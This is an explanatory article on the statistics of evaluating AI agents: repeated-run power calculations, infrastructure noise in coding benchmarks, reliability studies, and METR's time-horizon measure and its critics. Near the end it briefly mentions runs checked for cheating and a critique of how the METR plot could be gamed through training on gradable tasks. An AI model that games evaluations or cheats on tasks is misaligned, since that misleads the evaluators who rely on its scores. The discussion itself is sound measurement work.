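Before comparing two agents, an evaluator can calculate how many full runs of each it will take to detect a difference of a given size. If Δ is the difference and σ the standard deviation between full runs, the number needed is

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the agents are equally good, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference, called the power, at 80%. The factor of 2 is there because both agents' scores vary. With σ = 1.5 points, the median in the KTH study, and a gap of 2 points,

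n = 2 × (2.80 × 1.5 / 2)² = 8.8

so each agent needs nine full runs. The table gives the number of full runs per agent for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in the study.

| True gap | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula assumes that the evaluator already knows σ. If σ has to be estimated from the same runs, a 2-point gap requires closer to ten runs.

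With one full run of each agent, the evaluator would have about a 16% chance of detecting a true 2-point gap at σ = 1.5. The worse agent would score higher about 17% of the time, so a single comparison is slightly more likely to rank the agents wrongly than to establish the right order with confidence.

The nine runs only show which agent is better on these 500 tasks. Suppose the choice of tasks contributes half as much to the standard error of the difference as random variation does when each agent is run once, or about 1.1 points. Even after unlimited repeats, the 95% interval would extend about 2.1 points either way, so a 2-point lead could not be convincing evidence about tasks outside the benchmark.

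### How memory limits changed the scores

An agent's score can also depend on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0. Anthropic had noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of technical errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

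Each task runs in a container, a closed-off environment with its own share of memory and processing power. Terminal-Bench recommends how much of each to give every task. Anthropic's system had treated this amount as both a guarantee and a hard limit, so it shut down any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. The service behind the official leaderboard let containers exceed it temporarily.

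Anthropic then tested six settings, from this strict one to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strict setting, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). The reason for the improvement changed at about three times the recommended resources.

- **Up to three times the recommended amount**, the extra room mainly prevented crashes. The share of runs with technical errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%. Scores didn't change by more than chance could explain, because most of the agents that had crashed were not on the way to a correct solution.
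- **Beyond three times**, the extra room allowed agents to use methods that would otherwise have failed. Technical errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from a crash had passed, that would explain only 1.6 points of the rise.

The task bn-fit-modify, which involves fitting a statistical model to data, illustrates the second effect. Some models start by installing many standard data-analysis packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code for the task. Other models write the necessary mathematics from scratch, which takes very little memory. A tight limit therefore favours agents that use little memory, while a generous one favours agents that use large packages. Both are reasonable things to test, but two laboratories with different limits could rank the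 same two models differently.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of the benchmark's problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. That is about the typical standard deviation in the KTH study, but the difference isn't random. A lab that repeats its runs on the same machines will get the same advantage or disadvantage every time, so averaging won't remove it.

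Repeated runs can help when conditions change over time. Anthropic noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when many people are using them, though it hasn't measured this. It suggests running benchmarks at several times on several days. It also recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit, close enough that scores at the two differ by no more than chance. Until evaluators publish such details, Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead of less than 3 points.

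### Whether newer models vary less

The models in the KTH study were weak by current standards, and stronger ones might be steadier. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University used two benchmarks to test 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. One was GAIA, with 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. The other was 26 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench. The team left out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them. They set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, don't let users change it.

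Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. A task that the agent always passes or always fails counts as 1. Passing four times in five gives 0.36, and three times in five gives 0.04. Readers found an error in how the preprint had calculated this measure, and the figures below are the corrected ones.

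Three of Princeton's results pages, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, cover two years of progress:

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 of 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 of 26 |
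| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 of 26 |

The last column follows from the other figures if each agent attempted every task three times. The paper describes five attempts, but the accuracy scores fit three. With 26 tasks, 79.5% is 62 passes out of 78 attempts, and no whole number of passes out of 130 gives that percentage. Accuracy almost quadrupled from the oldest model to the newest, while the number of tasks with mixed results fell by only two, which could well be luck. The comparison is fair because the oldest model's accuracy is as far below 50% as the newest model's is above it, so their results had equal room to vary.

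Outcome consistency can mislead when agents differ in accuracy, because an agent that nearly always fails is very consistent. In Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA* results, the weakest agent answered 12.9% of questions correctly and had a consistency of 0.84. The four most accurate agents, at 68.5% to 79.2%, scored 0.83 or 0.84. These four had much more room to be inconsistent than the weakest agent, so the similar scores may hide the fact that they were steadier.

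The split between runs and tasks offers a fairer comparison. If C is the outcome consistency and a the accuracy, the share of the total variance that comes from variation between runs is

(1 − C) / (4a(1 − a))

This is about 36% for the weakest agent and 19% to 24% for the four most accurate ones. All these shares are slightly too low, because a few attempts per question don't reveal all the variation. So the best agents were steadier than the weakest one, given how often each succeeded. But a recent model can still be inconsistent. GPT-5.5, which *Agent: GPT-5.5* lists at 62.8% accuracy on GAIA, had a consistency of only 0.60, and variation between runs made up 43% of its variance.

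Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved only slightly in 24 months. They also found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest that large models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. Small models may also be consistent partly because they tend to fail more tasks every time. The study includes no models released since May 2026, so it can't show whether the latest ones are more consistent.

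Agents tended to use the same kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order, much as the two Django runs did. Accuracy also fell when the researchers reworded GAIA's questions, adding typos and abbreviations but keeping the meaning. Only one of the 15 agents kept all of its accuracy, most lost more than a tenth of theirs, and one lost about a third. Because real users phrase the same request differently, results will vary more between users than between runs with identical instructions.

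### What repeats cost

Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 hours of GPU time for 80 full runs of the two models they ran on their own hardware, or about 44 hours per run. Comparing two such agents with nine full runs each would take nearly 800 hours.

Larger models cost much more. Princeton's *GAIA Benchmark* leaderboard lists only one full run with Claude Opus 4, which cost $665.89. GAIA has a third as many tasks as SWE-bench Verified, so its scores vary more between full runs. If agents were as inconsistent on GAIA tasks as DeepSWE-preview was in R2E-Gym, the standard deviation would be about 2.6 points instead of 1.5, and detecting a 2-point gap would take 27 full runs of each agent. At that price, the comparison would cost about $36,000, roughly what Kapoor and colleagues spent on their whole leaderboard.

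Repeated runs are rarely worth the money for someone choosing an agent for everyday work. A 2-point difference is small compared with what a better scaffold can achieve, and one full run of each agent is enough to reveal a 10-point gap. Developers have more reason to repeat runs because they may test dozens of small changes, each worth a point or two at most. Without repeats, they will keep some changes that do nothing and discard some that help.

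New tasks, where available, are more useful than repeats because they reduce both kinds of error. But writing good tasks takes a lot of work. Cognition's maintainers needed over 40 hours for each one in FrontierCode, while repeating old tasks takes only computing time. Repeats also show whether an agent that solved a task once would solve it again, which new tasks can't.

A single extra full run is enough for a good estimate of how much an agent varies, if the evaluator compares the results task by task. For a task with success rate p, the chance that two attempts give different results is 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one attempt. If two full runs disagree on 22.5% of 500 tasks, the standard deviation of a full run is therefore

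√(0.225 / 2 / 500) ≈ 1.5 points

This estimate would be accurate to within about 8% if luck on one task doesn't affect another. The standard deviation of ten overall scores is much less precise because it doesn't use the results of individual tasks, so Wang recommends task-level estimates. An evaluator can start with two full runs, put the resulting σ into the power formula and decide whether more repeats are worth paying for. More repeats are least likely to be worthwhile when the benchmark has only a few tasks of the kind that matters most, as is the case with the hardest tasks in METR's measurements of task length.

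## Measuring task length with too few long tasks: METR's time horizon

A pass rate depends on how hard the benchmark's tasks are, which makes it difficult to compare agents tested years apart on different tasks. In March 2025 METR introduced the 50% time horizon, which measures an agent's ability by the length of task, in human working time, that it has a predicted 50% chance of completing. An agent with a two-hour horizon should pass about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

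The horizon isn't how long an agent can work on its own. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that lists the estimates, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't apply to every kind of work, because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR originally found that the leading models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and its chart of this trend became widely known. In 2026, the best agents began completing many of METR's longest tasks, so the estimates for individual models became very imprecise.

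### From pass or fail to a number of hours

The task set that METR adopted in January 2026, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person a second or so, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR calculates a horizon in four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to complete each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For times of one hour and four hours this gives two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. If METR has no successful times for a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.
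2. The agent attempts each task several times, typically eight, and each attempt passes or fails.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
4. METR repeats the fit on many random resamples of the data to find a confidence interval.

The curve is a logistic one:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's results most likely. It weights each task in a family of n tasks by 1/√n, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

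The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6. Its 80% horizon is then

12 hours × (1/4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 1.19 hours

or about 71 minutes. The rest of the curve looks like this:

| Human time | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 71 minutes | 80% |
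| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

To calculate the confidence interval, METR draws task families at random from its list, so some appear twice and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, then fits the curve again. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the end of the task set

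Claude Opus 4.6 led on this measure in early 2026, though newer models have since overtaken it. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it comes from extending the curve beyond METR's data.

To measure an agent's time horizon, METR needs both tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't, and it had nearly run out of the second kind. Of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably, according to Cotra. Understanding AI reports that David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

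Across all subjects, 31 of the 228 tasks have human times of eight hours or more. Suppose for simplicity that all 31 take 16 hours and that the slope is 0.6. Agents with very different horizons would then get quite similar results:

| True 50% horizon | Expected passes out of 31 |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | 11 |
| 12 hours | 14 |
| 24 hours | 17 |
| 48 hours | 20 |

The choice of tasks alone makes the number of passes vary, with a standard deviation of about 2.8. An agent that passes 17 of the 31 tasks could therefore easily have a true horizon of 12 hours or 48 hours.

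More attempts at the same tasks would add little information. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 26 models and found that in 83% of cases all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result. If the attempts had been independent and had succeeded at the rates the curve predicts, the figure would have been about 60%.

METR's January estimates imply that the horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The interval for this one model, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at that rate.

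A March 2026 note by METR shows how much a model's time horizon can depend on a few tasks. About 15% of the task set is public, and developers could in principle have trained their models on it. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research problems. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Claude Opus 4.6 also seems particularly good at optimisation problems in general. The high scores were probably legitimate, but a task set that happened to include fewer such problems would have given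 a much shorter horizon.

Changing the task set also changed the estimates for existing models. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228 in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR had also switched to different testing software, but this explained only a small part of the changes. Because the estimates for older models fell and those for recent models rose, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

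### How easy tasks bend the curve

An agent's result on a one-minute task is almost no help in deciding whether its horizon is 8 hours or 16, because it would almost certainly pass in both cases. The amount of information an attempt provides about the horizon is proportional to

p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's chance of success. This is 0.25 for a task at the horizon itself. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, it is only about 0.0014 for a one-minute task. It would take about 180 attempts at one-minute tasks to provide as much information as one attempt at a 12-hour task.

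Failures on easy tasks can still distort the estimate. METR's method penalises a curve by −ln(q) for each result, where q is the probability the curve assigned to that result. If the curve gave the agent a 50% chance of completing a task and the agent fails, the penalty is 0.69. If the chance was 99.9%, the penalty is 6.9, ten times as much.

Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks. The fitting procedure can account for these failures by flattening the curve, but a flatter curve also falls to 50% at a longer task length. For example, if an agent passes 66% of four-hour tasks, a curve through that point reaches 50% at 7.7 hours with a slope of 1, and at 12 hours with a slope of 0.6.

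METR tested this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Other models' 50% horizons changed much less, probably because the task set still had enough tasks that were too hard for them, which limited how much the curve could shift at the long-task end.

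### A mistake in the fit, and other possible curves

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software also penalised steep slopes. Statisticians often add such a penalty, known as regularisation, to keep a model from fitting noise, but METR considers it a mistake here. It made every curve slightly too flat, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Correcting the mistake reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

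The estimated time horizon also depends on the choice of a logistic curve. METR tried 11 alternatives, including curves that allow for a small chance of failure on even the easiest task. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

METR used cross-validation to test which curve best predicts results on new tasks, hiding one family of tasks at a time. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, slightly better than the method used for the official estimates. METR's figures imply that this curve would lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from the official 12 hours to about 8.4, which is still well inside the published interval.

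Nguyen and Fithian improved on the shared-slope curve by dropping the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold rise.

Most of the improvement in their predictions was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the result doesn't establish how good the newest models are. But difficulty might level off again somewhere beyond 30 hours, and an agent that reached that point would then seem to improve suddenly.

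### How long the tasks really take people

The human times are uncertain too, and METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty. METR compared different people's times on the same task and found that 80% of individual times were within about a factor of three of the task's true length. For researchers' estimates, the factor was about four, so a task estimated at 16 hours could well take anywhere from 4 to 64 hours.

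Averaging helps where METR has times from several successful attempts at a task. With four, 80% of the averages should be within a factor of about 1.7. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

This noise probably raises the measured time horizons of the strongest models. Some tasks are rated among the longest because someone overestimated how long they take, so a typical "20-hour" task is likely to take less than 20 hours. An agent that passes it gets credit for a longer task than it completed.

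METR tried to remove the effect with a technique called SIMEX. It added more and more artificial noise to the human times, measured how the horizon changed, and extended that trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. As a simpler check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%.

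METR's choice of people and its way of averaging also matter:

- The people METR timed didn't know the projects beforehand. An employee who did would probably finish sooner, so the measured times are longer than they would be in an ordinary job.
- Top engineers would also be faster than METR's contractors.
- METR ignores failed human attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. If someone gives up after ten hours, though, the task may well take more than ten hours.

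ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated the size of some of these effects in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14%, and taking failed attempts into account lengthened the horizons by 28–47%. This lengthening is about as large as METR's correction for noise but in the opposite direction, so it is hard to say whether 12 hours was too high or too low.

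### Critics, METR's replies and the cost of long tasks

*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for the leading models it discusses, so one or two extra successes could raise the time horizon significantly. If those 14 tasks alone determined the horizon and the curve's slope stayed at 0.6, going from seven passes to eight would lengthen it by about 60%. The other tasks also constrain the curve, so the real effect is smaller.

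The same post notes that most of these tasks involved cybersecurity or machine learning, which AI companies already train their models to do. The horizon could therefore rise faster than general ability, even if no company was trying to influence METR's chart. METR concedes part of this in a January 2026 note, explaining that companies can train on any task that a program can grade, so it is hard to write such tasks that don't overestimate how well models do in practice.

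METR's main reply is that it designed the measure to find a trend over several years, not to rank the latest models. The longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, and an error that doubled every model's horizon wouldn't change the doubling time. METR also thinks it matters little whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

The evidence mostly supports METR's trend. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But an error that affects only long tasks would change the trend, because only recent models' horizons depend on those tasks. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler couldn't test a related possibility, that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people.

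More long tasks would address most of these problems. METR agrees that it needs them, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated. But writing and timing the tasks is expensive, and METR says it originally did only as much as it needed for a reliable trend.

People's time is a large part of the cost. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so timing 31 tasks of at least eight hours takes at least 992 hours of skilled work. If each task took 40 hours, the total would be nearly 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years for one person. These figures assume that every attempt succeeds. Failed attempts cost money without producing a usable time.

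Unlike GDPval's expert grading, this work doesn't have to be repeated for every new model. Testing a model still takes METR one to two weeks, partly because people check suspicious runs for cheating.

Measuring time horizons at higher levels of reliability would require many more tasks. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones among them. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no agent could reach 99% at any length.

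METR also wants long tasks in which later steps depend on what happened earlier, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new fault. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because many people or agents could work on them in parallel. Most real projects that last for months also involve working with other people, but none of METR's tasks required the agent to work with a person.

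In March 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, doubted that METR could write new software tasks hard enough to keep up with agents for the rest of the year. By May METR had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

### The November 2026 task set

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new estimates and new set of tasks that METR released on 20 November. The set includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

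*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Every task in the previous set was shorter than a week, so METR could have estimated such a horizon from that set only by extending the curve beyond its data.

Even with the new tasks, most of the human times are still estimates. If these estimates are as noisy as METR's earlier ones, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take a person anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but a general tendency to overestimate the times for long tasks would not.

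METR has gone back to grading some of the open-ended tasks by hand. In one, a model designs an evaluation that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff score it. They found none of the designs useful. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

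The horizon may also be much shorter for everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from METR's chart with internal data from two AI companies. Naam estimated that the horizon for real work at an 80% success rate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The projections were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Naam's projected figures came from estimates based on the models' scores on a different index, not from METR's own measurements, so the comparison is weak evidence of an error in METR's method. A gap of this size is still plausible, because METR had found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when agents had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. METR also warns that its tasks are much tidier than most paid work, and that agents do considerably worse when people judge the whole result instead of running tests.
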